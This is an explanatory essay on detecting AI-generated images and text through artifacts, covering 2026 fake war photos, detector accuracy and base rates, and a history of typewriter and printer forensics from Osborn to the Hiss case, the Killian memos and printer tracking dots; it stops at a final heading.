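# Will Artifacts in AI-Generated Images and Text Keep Helping to Detect Misuse?

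## What a detector's edge is, and three ways to lose it

In forensics, an artifact is a regularity that a production process unintentionally leaves in its output. Typewriters, printers and cameras leave artifacts, and so do generators, the AI models that produce images or text. Fact-checkers, publishers and teachers look for artifacts when they doubt that a picture came from a camera or an essay from a person, and companies sell software to find them. Here, a detector is any procedure that labels an item as machine-made or not.

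In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 pictures from its database. They came from an Iranian photo agency, SalamPix, and had reached newsrooms across Europe through the French agency Abaca Press. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, examined SalamPix pictures for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), which had itself published some. In a street scene supposedly taken after a missile strike on Tehran, the writing on a wall and a car belonged to no script, and the walls of a building bulged. In another picture, a gunman wore two different shoes and was missing part of the right hand.

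According to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, the forensics company Neuramancer also used software to examine five suspect pictures for the magazine Der Spiegel. It judged three of them likely to be AI-generated, found traces of the generator Flux 2 in a fourth, and cleared the fifth. Kaptur's *A Question of Trust* reports that the first alarm came from a tip by the Belgian agency Belga, not from artifacts, and that ANP then checked the files' metadata and the images themselves.

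Baig and Kietzmann also looked at an older SalamPix picture, of a protest in November 2022. It had different faults, which they call typical of that time, including fingers that seemed to be made of wood and a distorted face. The change from 2022 to 2026 has two possible explanations. Generators may be leaving fewer traces each year, until a detector has nothing left to find. Or new traces may be replacing the old ones, in which case the method keeps working as long as someone retrains the detectors. Telling these apart takes some definitions and a little arithmetic.

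### Artifacts that people see and artifacts that software finds

*ManiFPT* (Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2024) defines artifacts in generated images mathematically. It treats all realistic photographs as a surface within the much larger space of possible images. The artifact in a generated image x is the difference x − x*, where x* is the closest point to x on that surface. A generator's fingerprint, by which one can recognise it, is the set of these differences over everything it can produce. Because the true surface is unknown, *ManiFPT* uses the nearest of the generator's training photographs as x*, measuring distance in pixel values, in frequencies or in the internal features of a neural network. Another network, given only these differences, identified the source generator more accurately than earlier methods had.

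The definition misses differences in frequency. Suppose that every picture from some generator could pass for a photograph, but that people in them smile far more often than people in photographs do. Each difference x − x* is zero, yet a detector could still use the excess of smiles. Text has many such cases, since people use stock phrases too and only the frequency of a phrase points to a machine. So "artifact" here covers any unintended regularity, including a skewed frequency.

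Some artifacts are visible to anyone who looks closely. In *Synthetic Photography Detection*, Mathys, Willi and Meier (2024) sorted those in generated photographs into six groups: impossible physics (a shadow that does not fit its window), faulty geometry, faulty anatomy, garbled text, smears and other distortions, and scenes that make no sense, such as a table with more place settings than chairs. They also warn that real eyes and teeth are irregular, so one odd pupil is weak evidence that a photograph was generated.

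In writing, the visible artifacts are habits of style. According to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, The New York Times analysed the novel *Shy Girl* and found gaps in logic, too many melodramatic adjectives and a heavy reliance on groups of three. A test by the founder of the detection company Pangram suggested that AI had generated 78% of the text. Mia Ballard, the novel's author, denies using AI and blames an editor for the passages.

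Visible artifacts have become rarer in images. An expert in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) judged that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and other obvious flaws had largely disappeared. But some traces remain that untrained people miss. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that researchers at the Australian National University taught people to attend to six features of faces, which nearly doubled their accuracy at picking out generated ones. In some cases accuracy came close to perfect, according to *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026).

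Other artifacts are statistical and can't be seen by looking at the image. In *How To Spot Fake AI Photos* (2025), Hany Farid, who works on digital image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, demonstrated one with two pictures of dogs, one from a camera and one from a generator. He extracted the residual noise from each, which is the faint graininess that remains once the scene is removed. The two residues looked alike. Farid then applied a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into repeating waves and records the strength of each, and a star-like pattern appeared only for the generated dog. A ripple too weak to notice at any one spot adds up when it repeats across the picture. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated 'Photo'* (2025) describes two further checks from Farid, on whether parallel lines converge to a single point and whether shadows fit the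 light.

A generator that draws better hands may still leave statistical artifacts, because the two faults have separate causes. A malformed hand is an error about what the world contains, and such errors become rarer with more training data or a larger model. Periodic patterns can come from the computation itself. Many generators build a picture by enlarging a small grid in steps, and some enlarging operations leave a faint checkerboard whatever the picture shows. Song and colleagues found that the enlarging method and the quantity that training minimises had the greatest effect on a generator's fingerprint. Developers also have less reason to remove these patterns than to fix hands, because customers hardly ever complain about a pattern they cannot see. These are reasons to expect statistical artifacts to outlast visible ones, but a model that matched real photographs closely enough would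 have neither.

Watermarks, which developers add to output on purpose, are a separate kind of evidence from artifacts, though a single picture may carry both. In October 2026 Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a picture that supposedly showed signs of fertility. One label read "feritle", a misspelling that is an artifact. Hive's detector rated the picture 99.9% likely to be AI-generated, presumably based on other artifacts. Google's SynthID tool, which looks for a watermark that Google embeds, confirmed that the picture came from Google's AI.

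### How good a detector is, and how far to trust a flag

Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold set by whoever runs the detector. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine-made items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine items that it flags. The detector's edge is TPR minus FPR. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% has an edge of 0.89. One that flags half of the machine-made items and half of the genuine ones has an edge of zero, the same as a coin toss. The largest edge that any detector can have equals the total variation distance between machine-made and genuine items, which measures how far two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. A long dispute over text detection is about that limit.

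Researchers often report a different number, the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-made item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. For a detector that answers only yes or no, the AUC is (1 + edge) / 2 if ties count as half, so the detector above has an AUC of about 0.945.

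None of these numbers tells an editor how likely a flagged picture is to be fake. That also depends on the base rate p, the share of machine-made items among everything that the detector examines. The share of flags that are right is

TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

According to Baig and Kietzmann, DW received an average of 140,000 agency images a day in early 2026. The table gives the expected results of running a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% on that many images, at three base rates.

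| Base rate | Machine-made images | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 21 | 19 | 1,400 | about 1% |
| 1% | 1,400 | 1,260 | 1,386 | about 48% |
| 30% | 42,000 | 37,800 | 980 | about 97% |

The detector and its edge are the same in every row. The lowest base rate comes from Kaptur, which cites a survey in which openly AI-made images made up 0.015% of German agencies' catalogues. The true share is presumably higher, because that figure leaves out unlabelled AI images. Still, a picture desk that dropped every flagged image would mostly discard genuine news photographs. A social media account that posts one AI picture after another is closer to the bottom row.

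When fakes are rare, a low FPR matters more than a high TPR, so two detectors with the same edge can differ greatly in how often their flags are right. A detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 10% has an edge of 0.89, the same as the detector in the table. At a base rate of 1%, only about 9% of its flags are right, compared with 48% for the detector in the table.

False positives also do damage in a war. The Guardian and The Telegraph published as authentic the pictures that photojournalist Erfan Kouchari took after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March 2026. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* describes how a user on X then posted "heatmap overlays" and answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, and declared the photographs very likely AI-generated. Abaca, the agency that had passed on SalamPix's fakes, also distributed Kouchari's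 pictures.

### Staleness, shrinkage and evasion

A detector can lose its edge in three ways. Staleness is the loss when a fixed detector is used on newer generators, which leave different artifacts from those in its training data. Shrinkage is the loss that remains even for a detector trained on the newest generators, because they leave less to find. Evasion is the loss when someone alters an item to escape detection.

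The next table uses invented numbers. Each cell gives one detector's edge on one generator's output. Developers trained the old detector only on the old generator's output, and the retrained detector on output from both generators.

| | Old generator | New generator | New generator, output altered to escape detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Retrained detector | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

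The old detector's edge falls from 0.90 to 0.35 when the new generator arrives. Retraining raises it to 0.75, so 0.40 of the 0.55 loss was staleness and the remaining 0.15 is shrinkage. The loss would have been all staleness if the retrained detector had reached 0.90 on the new generator, and all shrinkage if it had stayed at 0.35. The old detector's scores would be the same in all three cases, so a falling score for a fixed detector does not prove that artifacts are shrinking. Comparing altered and unaltered output from the same generator shows the effect of evasion, which lowers the retrained detector's edge by 0.25.

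I have let the retrained detector do slightly worse than the old one on the old generator, 0.82 against 0.90.

Retraining often causes this kind of loss. *SAIDO* (2025) describes how detectors that take in new data can lose much of their earlier ability, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Shrinkage is therefore best measured by comparing the scores of the strongest detector for each generator. Comparing only the two scores in the retrained detector's row, 0.82 and 0.75, would give a shrinkage of 0.07 instead of 0.15. The 0.15 is provisional, since more training data or a better design might recover part of the loss.

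A detector's operator will find it hard to notice that the detector has gone stale. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) considers a detector with a fixed threshold and no labelled images from future generators, facing someone who uses a newer tool. The paper likens this to malware detection, where new families of malicious software appear after a classifier is already in service. Genuine photographs do not change when a company releases a new generator, so the detector's FPR stays the same and it only loses accuracy by missing more fakes. If the old detector in the table has an FPR of 1%, its TPR drops from 91% to 36%. Its operator sees fewer flags, which looks just like a fall in the number of fakes. At a base rate of 30%, about 94% of the remaining flags are right, so they may look trustworthy even though the detector misses nearly two thirds of the machine-made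 images.

The same caution applies to some published evidence. *Beyond Artifacts* (2025) converts each image into a list of numbers, its features, and measures the distance between the average features of real images and those of one generator's images. For generators outside the training set, this distance often falls, and the paper describes their output as nearly indistinguishable from real images. But a detector's features reflect the generators in its training data, so a small distance shows that the old artifacts are missing. A detector trained on the new generator might still find others. This caveat also applies to measurements of how image detectors have decayed since 2022.

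Ordinary processing can also weaken artifacts, even when no one is trying to hide them. *Beyond Artifacts* raises the concern that a picture degrades as it passes through a chain of real-world processing. A fair comparison between old and new generators has to put both sets of images through the same processing.

### Which machine, or a machine at all?

Forensic examiners used artifacts long before AI generators existed, but mostly to work out which machine had produced a document. SWGDOC (2013), a standard for examining typewritten items, covers comparisons between a questioned item and known ones, and between several questioned items. Examiners distinguish class characteristics, which all machines of one make or model share, from individual characteristics, which separate one machine from others of the same model. On a typewriter, the typeface is a class characteristic and a letter chipped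 by years of use is an individual one. ASTM (2007), another standard for typewriter examination, says class characteristics "associate individuals as members of a group". Firearm Examiner Training's *Physical Characteristics* adds that a gun's class characteristics follow from its design, so they exist before anyone manufactures it.

A generator has no such wear. Copies of one model run the same calculations on every computer, so the traces of Flux 2 in the Tehran explosion picture point to a tool but not to the person who used it. In the older terms, these traces are closer to a class characteristic.

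Deciding whether a machine made something is in one respect harder than deciding which machine made it. An examiner can trace a letter to one of five typewriters using differences among those five, but a detector of generated pictures needs some difference between everything cameras record and everything generators produce. The two tasks are still connected, because if two generators both matched real photographs perfectly, their output would also match each other's, and nobody could tell which of them had made a picture.

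The newer question does not always have a yes-or-no answer either. A widely shared photograph from the war showed a US pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti local after parachuting from a jet. The pilot appeared to have four fingers on each hand. An AFP report carried by Al-Monitor (2026) lists the photograph among authentic images that someone had "enhanced" with AI. The event was real but the fingers were an artifact, so neither "machine-made" nor "genuine" fits the picture.

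## Typewriters and printers, 1890s to 2010s

The idea that an expert could trace a typed page to one machine appeared in fiction and in court at about the same time. In an 1891 story by Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes recognises a man's typewriter by a slurred "e", a defect in the tail of the "r" and fourteen other faults. According to *A History of Forgery* (Bradford and Bradford, 1992), the first typewriter case to go to a court for review was Levy v. Rust, in New Jersey two years later. An expert sat beside the judge and took him through the typing with a magnifying glass. The judge, who cited no earlier typewriter case, found precisely the same peculiarities in it as in seven suspect papers.

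The New York document examiner Albert Osborn then described the method in detail in *Questioned Documents* (1910). The 2013 SWGDOC standard still has the same main steps.

### From the page to the machine

On most typewriters of Osborn's day, each key swung a metal bar towards the paper, and a raised letter at the end of the bar struck an inked ribbon. The examiner began with the class characteristics, which give the make and model. An ordinary machine gave every character the same width, a tenth of an inch. Printers' type varied in width, so typewriter makers had to draw new alphabets, stretching narrow letters such as "i" and squeezing wide ones such as "m", and each maker did this a little differently. More than 95% of machines used roughly the same size of type, yet Osborn found that no two standard makes had the same letter shapes, apart from a few recent ones under common management.

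Makers also changed their designs over the years, which sometimes let an examiner date a page. In 1903 a Wisconsin court considered whether a typed document dated 7 August 1893 was genuine. It came from a Smith-Premier machine and contained hundreds of capital letters, all of a narrow design that the company introduced in 1896. Investigators found the typewriter and brought it to court, and the evidence showed that someone had typed the document in 1903, a few months before the trial. A design that did not yet exist proves that a page was typed after its stated date, but a forger who uses an old enough machine leaves no such error.

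To get from the model to the individual machine, Osborn compared the printed letters in five ways.

| What the examiner compares | What can differ | What it mostly points to |
|---|---|---|
| Design, size and proportions of the letters | Two makers draw the "r" or the "t" differently | Make and model |
| Alignment | One letter always prints too high, too low or to one side | The individual machine |
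| Slant | One letter leans a few degrees | The individual machine |
| Pressure | One letter prints darker on one side, because its face meets the roller unevenly | The individual machine |
| Condition of the type | A letter has a break, a dent or a worn foot | The individual machine |

To check alignment, Osborn imagined each letter in its own rectangle, a tenth of an inch wide and a sixth of an inch high. The letter can sit in the middle or be off in any of eight directions, so it has nine possible positions. He laid a glass plate with a ruled grid over the page to see which position a letter occupied.

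Even new typewriters usually differed slightly, and the differences grew with use as the metal letters wore down or knocked against each other. Osborn accepted that two perfect machines would produce indistinguishable pages until use had affected them differently, but he added that no machine proved perfect under critical examination. Wear could also date a page, because an examiner with a series of dated documents from one typewriter could see when a dent first appeared. If the dent dated from early 1910, any page that showed it but was dated December 1908 was a fraud.

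A single word was sometimes enough to match typing to a machine. Osborn printed fourteen specimens of the word "checks", two from each of seven machines of the same kind. A reader can match six of the seven pairs from defects such as a broken "h" or a "k" that prints too high. The seventh machine was almost perfect, and Osborn conceded that identifying its work would take more than those six letters.

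*Examination of a Typewritten Document* (Attenberger and Kanaskie, 1981) set out the FBI's guidelines for investigators, under which the examination still covered spacing, type style, and defects in characters and alignment. Investigators had to retype the whole questioned text on the suspect machine, including its typing errors, so that the laboratory could compare the same text in both documents. Under the SWGDOC standard, one significant difference at any stage is enough to rule out a machine. To identify a machine as the source, the examiner must find significant agreement and no differences that he or she cannot explain.

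### What examiners claimed

Osborn wrote that the individuality of typewriting could reach a certainty that "may almost be described as absolute proof". He backed this with a calculation. Suppose a page has three broken letters, three letters out of alignment, three that print unevenly and one that leans. If one machine in ten has each of these faults, the chance that a machine has all ten is

(1/10)¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion.

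He thought even this too cautious, since the chance of a particular break in a particular letter would be closer to 1 in 500. With that figure for the three broken letters, the overall chance falls to 1 in 1.25 quadrillion.

Osborn chose the fractions for illustration and did not count faults on a sample of machines. He also multiplied them, which is correct only if the faults are independent. He did not establish that they are, and his own description of typewriters gives reasons to doubt it. Letters get damaged when they collide, and one collision can damage more than one of them. On a machine with a shift key, the capital and small forms of a letter are on the same metal bar, so bending the bar moves both. If one accident broke all three letters in his example, three of the ten fractions should be replaced by one, and the odds become 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 billion.

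That is still far from chance, and the method had some successes confirmed by more than expert opinion. In 1908 a committee of the US House of Representatives investigated anonymous typed letters about submarine contracts. Witnesses identified the machine, and the writer confirmed their testimony by confessing before the inquiry ended. One confession does not give an error rate, though. Police Chief Magazine's *Investigation of Typed Documents* concludes that identification "can be carried to a state of certainty", based on the experience of the people who had studied the subject over 35 years. The detectors in the previous section have a measured false positive rate, whereas typewriter identification relied on experience and a hypothetical multiplication.

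Osborn's odds also apply only to coincidence, so they can't be used to estimate how likely it is that somebody copied one machine's faults onto another.

### The duplicate typewriter in the Hiss case

In 1948 Whittaker Chambers, a former Communist, produced typed copies of State Department papers and said Alger Hiss, a former official there, had given them to him in the 1930s. The copies became known as the Baltimore Documents. Hiss denied the accusation under oath, and a grand jury indicted him for perjury. The first jury could not agree on a verdict, and a second jury convicted him in January 1950.

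The FBI's document examiner, Feehan, compared the Baltimore Documents with letters from the Hiss household's typewriter and testified that the same machine had typed both. The defence brought an old Woodstock typewriter, No. 230,099, to the trial. Hiss, his wife and several defence witnesses identified it as the family's machine, and defence counsel told the jury that his own experts agreed with Feehan.

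Two years later Hiss asked for a new trial on the theory that No. 230,099 was a fake. His lawyers argued that Chambers had built it, or had friends build it, to match the Hiss typewriter, and had used it to type the documents. Goddard (1952), the judge who had presided over the conviction, weighed the theory at length in *United States v. Hiss*.

The defence lawyer Chester Lane had commissioned such a forgery to show that it was possible. In 1950 he asked Martin Tytell, a typewriter engineer, whether anyone could build a machine whose output an expert would mistake for another machine's. Tytell thought so, particularly if he could have the original in front of him. Lane wanted to know whether typed samples would be enough, since those were all Chambers could have had. Tytell took the job, and he and his helpers worked without access to the original. Goddard estimates that it took them more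 than a year.

Lane then had two experts test the result. Evelyn Ehrlich, a specialist in spurious prints, received unlabelled samples from Tytell's machine and from No. 230,099. She found the type extraordinarily similar, but under a microscope at 30 times magnification she saw a few consistent differences and sorted the samples into two groups. She did this again with a later batch, and Lane confirmed that she had sorted them correctly. Elizabeth McCarthy, an examiner of questioned documents, could also tell the machines apart by a few characters, though she believed that an expert would find it "difficult if not impossible".

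At the trial, Feehan had shown the jury ten characters with the same defects in both sets of documents. Ehrlich thought that Tytell's machine and No. 230,099 shared many more than ten such defects, although they were different typewriters. McCarthy concluded for the defence that any identification based on ten characters was "absolutely worthless". Goddard replied that Feehan had compared every character and shown the jury only some as examples, and that the defence had not cross-examined Feehan about it.

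He was right about what Feehan had done, but the experiment still weakens the kind of argument Osborn made. Two machines are very unlikely to share ten defects by accident, but the match proves very little if somebody put the defects there. The copy was imperfect, since a closer look at more characters still distinguished the two machines.

McCarthy's other findings helped the prosecution. She compared the Baltimore Documents, the Hiss letters and typing from No. 230,099, and found no substantial consistent differences. Had she not considered forgery, she would have concluded that one machine typed them all. Goddard contrasted this with McCarthy's ability to recognise Tytell's work. If No. 230,099 was a fake, it was a better one than a specialist had managed to make in over a year. Ehrlich, however, believed that No. 230,099 could not have typed some of the Hiss letters, but she had trouble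 working with the papers and reached no definite opinion on the Baltimore Documents.

The defence also looked for signs of tampering in the typewriter itself. Daniel Norman, an industrial chemist, found irregular blobs of solder on 29 of its 42 keys, type from different batches of metal, and odd tool marks. Three men who had run the Woodstock factory answered that the amount of solder always varied, type came from a mixed stockpile, and the marks looked like ordinary wear.

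The defence also used the serial number, 230,099, to argue that the typewriter was made too late to be the Hiss family's. It said that, according to Woodstock's records, No. 204,500 was made around 1 January 1929 and the factory made 11,914 machines in the next six months. Woodstock had also skipped 13,452 serial numbers at unknown points during the year. Even if every skip came before July, the count would have reached only 229,866 by the end of June, so No. 230,099 would date from July at the earliest. Mrs Hiss's father, the first owner of the family typewriter, was already using an apparently new Woodstock on 8 July. The argument therefore left a margin of only days, and it relied on an approximate starting date. An executive of the company that later took over the plant dated No. 230,000 to April or May. Woodstock's factory manager had suggested July or August in a letter but would not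 sign an affidavit saying so. Donald Doud, another document examiner whom the defence consulted, also declined to support the forgery theory.

Goddard refused a new trial, and most of his reasons had nothing to do with typeface. Chambers would have had only about three months, between August and November 1948, to build a matching typewriter, which had taken the defence's specialists at least a year. Nothing showed that he had the skill, tools or materials, and he had broken with the Communist friends who might have helped. He would have needed to know where to plant the fake so that Hiss would find it, and he would have risked somebody finding the real machine. Chambers had also produced notes admittedly in Hiss's handwriting, which the typewriter theory did not explain.

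The comparison of three months with a year is weaker than Goddard made it sound. Tytell said part of the delay came from the many months it took to find a willing and impartial examiner to check his progress. A forger without an examiner would have worked faster, though probably less accurately.

Other people had tried the same trick with mixed results. Bradford and Bradford describe a New York lawyer named Risley, who had added the words "the same" to another lawyer's affidavit. Before his trial, he had a mechanic alter a second Underwood typewriter to match his own, hoping to show that the words could have come from elsewhere. An expert proved that the altered machine was different, and the mechanic later admitted that he should have made more changes. During the Second World War, according to the same account, British intelligence rebuilt an Olivetti to match the typewriter of an Italian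 airline executive's secretary. They used it to forge a letter insulting President Vargas of Brazil, who then cancelled the airline's landing rights. Unlike Risley's forgery, the letter did not have to get past a document examiner in court.

### New machines remove some traces and add others

Later typewriters replaced the swinging bars with a single interchangeable element that carried all the characters. It was a ball, a thimble or a flat "daisy wheel" with a letter at the end of each spoke. Typists could swap elements to change the style of type halfway down a page, and could move an element to another compatible machine, even one of a different make. A chipped letter therefore identified the element, and the machine only if the two had stayed together. Letters also stopped drifting out of line separately, because they no longer had their own bars.

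The new mechanisms left other marks. SWGDOC describes how faults in the parts that tilt and rotate the ball on a ball machine shift whole groups of letters together. In metal-plated elements, a particle trapped under the plating could leave a bead that printed a dot or pierced the paper. Electronic typewriters could hold data in memory, so examiners had to learn how each model worked to avoid erasing it. But classification became harder. In 1998, Moryan noted in *Cause of Typewriter Printwheel Damage Observed in the Questioned Document* that manufacturers of different brands bought type from the same suppliers, so two makes could have nearly identical letters.

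The carbon ribbon was the most revealing addition. It was used only once and moved forward after every keystroke, so it kept a sharp outline of each letter in order, whereas older fabric ribbons ran back and forth until the impressions blurred together. In *Identifying the Typewriter Ribbon Used to Write a Letter*, Hilton (1972) describes what he could learn from a carbon ribbon.

The case was a dispute over an estate. The widow, one of three executors, had produced a letter that her husband had supposedly written before their marriage, and two examiners had testified that it was forged. She then offered another letter, dated 3 September 1957, which referred to the disputed one and had a photocopy of it attached. If the September letter was genuine, the examiners were probably wrong.

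Investigators found the IBM typewriter that had produced the September letter. When a secretary tried to type fresh samples on it, the ribbon jammed, and she found some 20 to 30 yards of tangled, used ribbon in the discard chamber. Hilton pieced the torn sections together and read them against a white surface. The text of the September letter appeared three times on the ribbon, so he still had to show which typing had produced the letter in evidence.

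The typing errors settled the match between the letter and the ribbon. At five places in the letter, the typist had erased a mistake and typed over it, but both the mistake and the correction remained on the ribbon. The letter had "Pierce" where the ribbon had "Piersce", because the typist had first hit an "s". The ribbon also had "Afgree" for "agree" and "Eeverything" for "everything". The letter's three uncorrected spelling errors appeared on the ribbon too. The ribbon did not advance for spaces, so its words ran together, and Hilton had to explain this to the court with photographs of the whole eight- or nine-foot stretch.

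IBM's records showed that the company had built the typewriter in France in 1958, a year after the date on the letter. A few days before the trial, a lawyer noticed a small sticker on the machine from a local typewriter agency. The agency's owner recognised the serial number and said he had first rented the machine to the widow in January 1966, about two weeks before she offered the letter in evidence. The court rejected the letter. None of this evidence depended on worn type, though Hilton found two letters with worn feet on the ribbon that would have tied the ribbon to the machine if they had been separated.

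The carbon ribbon did not stay useful on every typewriter. Hilton observed in a footnote that the ribbon on IBM's Selectric II, released in autumn 1971, took five impressions in the same area, so the letters overlapped and no one could read them.

### When a shared fault looks like an individual one

Daisy wheels gave a concrete example of the independence problem in Osborn's calculation. Plastic wheels chip easily, and the chips can be excellent evidence. Moryan examined a page that still had a small grain of sand embedded in it. The typist had struck an "A" on the grain, and the impact had damaged that letter on the wheel. Few other wheels will have hit a grain of sand with the same letter in the same way.

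Other damage has a common cause, such as users putting the wheel into a Smith Corona machine backwards. When the machine started up, it spun the wheel to find its starting position, and typing on the reversed wheel then damaged some of the characters. If the damage always falls on the same letters, everyone who makes this mistake will get much the same defects, and an examiner could mistake one wheel's output for another's. *An Update on the Study of the Randomness of Smith Corona Typescript* (2004), by Manzolillo and Muehlberger, two forensic examiners at the US Postal Inspection Service, tested whether this happens.

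The examiners used four typing systems and seven printwheels. Correctly inserted wheels behaved consistently. In 75% of the tests with a reversed wheel, the reversal affected the starting spin and could have caused random defects. In one test, the examiners struck keys for characters on the side of the wheel opposite the alignment character, and only a limited number of characters were damaged. A single wrong insertion could cause many defects at once.

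That last result matters most for a calculation like Osborn's, because an examiner who finds ten matching defects might multiply ten small fractions when all ten defects come from one mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users have reversed one wheel in ten, and that a reversed wheel is equally likely to stop at any of its 96 characters. If the stopping place determines which letters break, the chance that another wheel has the same ten defects is 1 in 960, not 1 in 10 billion. If the wheel tends to stop in one of four places, the chance is 1 in 40.

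In this small study, the examiners tried only four starting characters and recorded where the wheel stopped only to the nearest quarter turn, or 24 characters. In 2004 they announced further tests with random starting positions and a count of how often each character broke. SWGDOC also warns that some features can be both class and individual characteristics, depending on the model and the kind of defect. Camera examiners later had the same difficulty with "non-unique artifacts," which different cameras can share.

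### Anachronism and bad copies: the Killian memos

On 8 September 2004 the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* broadcast four memos about George W. Bush's service as a pilot in the Texas Air National Guard, supposedly written by his commander, Jerry Killian, in 1972 and 1973. Within hours, bloggers argued that the memos looked like they had been made on a modern word processor. Two days later CBS answered one of the objections, about a small raised "th" after a number, by showing a genuine Guard document from 1968 that also contained a "th".

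The panel that reviewed the affair for CBS consulted Peter Tytell, a document examiner and the son of the man who had built the Hiss duplicate. According to *Panel Observations Peter Tytell's Analysis of Typestyle Issues*, he recognised the 1968 "th" in about five seconds as coming from an Olympia manual typewriter, which had a key for it. The Olympia's "th" was underlined and sat no higher than the number beside it, while the memo's "th" had no underline and rose well above the number.

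The memos used proportional spacing, in which an "i" is narrower than an "m" and which most typewriters of the early 1970s could not produce. Tytell then looked for a typewriter that matched. He found none among the proportional designs in the Haas Atlas, a reference collection of typewriter typestyles, or among IBM's 18 proportional Selectric designs from 1971–72. The nearest candidate was the IBM Selectric Composer, an expensive machine mainly for printers, whose Press Roman type resembles Times New Roman. But Press Roman's capital "M" and "W" were wider than those in the memos, its "G" had a larger opening, and the leg of its "R" had a different length. Tytell concluded that someone had produced the memos on a computer in Times New Roman, which before the 1980s existed only on typesetting equipment.

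The argument is the same as in the Wisconsin case a century earlier, but the material was poorer. CBS had only faxes and photocopies, and copying had blurred the letters. Tytell acknowledged that comparing them was "to some extent a subjective call". He worked at three times magnification, whereas Ehrlich had needed thirty times to distinguish Tytell senior's machine from the Woodstock. On a photocopy, an examiner can still see the width of an "M", but small chips and uneven pressure may have vanished or come from the copier.

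This makes poor copies more useful for exposing a fake than for authenticating a document. One feature that no machine of the period could produce is enough to discredit a memo, but a memo without any visible feature of that kind could still be a careful forgery. The examiner CBS had cited in support of a signature later said he could not authenticate documents so far removed from the originals.

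Elimination also needs a complete list of alternatives. The panel found Tytell's reasoning "credible and persuasive" but was not certain that he had accounted for every typestyle available at the time. PBS (2005) reported that the panel faulted CBS for failing to follow basic journalistic standards.

### Printers: uneven bands and deliberate dots

Letters in a computer font don't wear down, because every "e" on a page comes from the same digital outline. To identify the printer, an examiner has to look at how it put the letters on paper.

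In a laser printer, a drum picks up toner and transfers it to the page. Small imperfections in the gears and motor make the drum's speed vary slightly, which leaves faint light and dark bands across the paper. In the 2000s, engineers at Purdue University used this banding to identify printers. It shows most clearly in solid areas, but ordinary documents contain few of them, so the engineers also analysed the texture inside printed letters, particularly the "e". The spacing of the bands depends largely on the gears, so it is closer to a class characteristic than to an individual mark such as the dent in a typewriter's "e". The Purdue group also worked on deliberately varying the bands to hide information in a printout.

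Some manufacturers already did something similar with colour laser printers. In November 2004 the magazine PC World reported that several companies' printers encoded a serial number on every page, as quoted in a background paper by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The US Secret Service acknowledged that the marks were part of a deal with selected manufacturers to catch counterfeiters, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. Xerox had said that only the Secret Service could read the marks.

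In 2005 an EFF-led team decoded the tracking dots from the Xerox DocuColor line of printers. The team compared test pages that supporters had sent in. It also printed the same page repeatedly on one machine and saw that one part of the dot pattern stayed the same while another slowly changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. The constant part held the serial number, and the changing part held the date and time.

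EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains how to read the pattern of yellow dots that the printer repeats across every colour page. The dots are less than a millimetre across and nearly invisible in white light, but look black under a blue lamp. They sit in a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, and each column stands for a number. The rows below the top one are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the reader adds up the values of the rows that have a dot. The top row is a check, where the printer adds a dot if one is needed to make the number of dots in the column odd.

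Four of the columns encode the serial number, two digits at a time, from right to left. For a printer with serial number 00654321, they look like this.

| Row | Column 11 | Column 12 | Column 13 | Column 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | | ● | ● | ● |
| 64 | | | ● | |
| 32 | | ● | | |
| 16 | ● | | | |
| 8 | | ● | | |
| 4 | ● | | | |
| 2 | | ● | | |
| 1 | ● | ● | ● | |
| Value | 21 | 43 | 65 | 00 |

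The leftmost column of the grid checks the rows in the same way. If someone misreads one dot, one row and one column will have an even number of dots, and the error is where they cross.

An examiner has to argue that an accidental trace, such as a dent or a band, is rare enough to identify a machine, whereas the maker gives each printer its own number and repeats it over the whole page with built-in error checking. In 1910 Osborn suggested that typewriter makers deliberately alter their type at least every five years, even when the machine did not need it, so that courts could date documents. He added that a few makers had already changed designs to help them tell the age of their machines. Watermarks in AI output are likewise added deliberately to help identify it later.

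Deliberate marks help only people who know the code, and only where a maker has taken part. EFF's 2005 work covered only Xerox DocuColor machines. The conference slides *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007) list the date on some Epson and Konica Minolta pages as partly decoded and the serial number as not yet decoded. Canon's pattern looked chaotic, although it repeated. According to the slides, a printer without yellow dots may still carry some other code.

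The dots became famous again in 2017, when Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, sent a classified report to the news site The Intercept. The published copy carried yellow dots, from which outside researchers decoded a printing date of 9 May 2017. The FBI affidavit supporting her arrest does not mention the dots, though many people assumed that they had exposed her. It cites creases in the copy that the outlet had shown to the government, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. An internal audit then narrowed the search to six people who had printed it, and found that one of them, Winner, had been in email contact with the outlet from her work computer. The dots could have confirmed which printer she used and when.

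### Why typewriter identification faded

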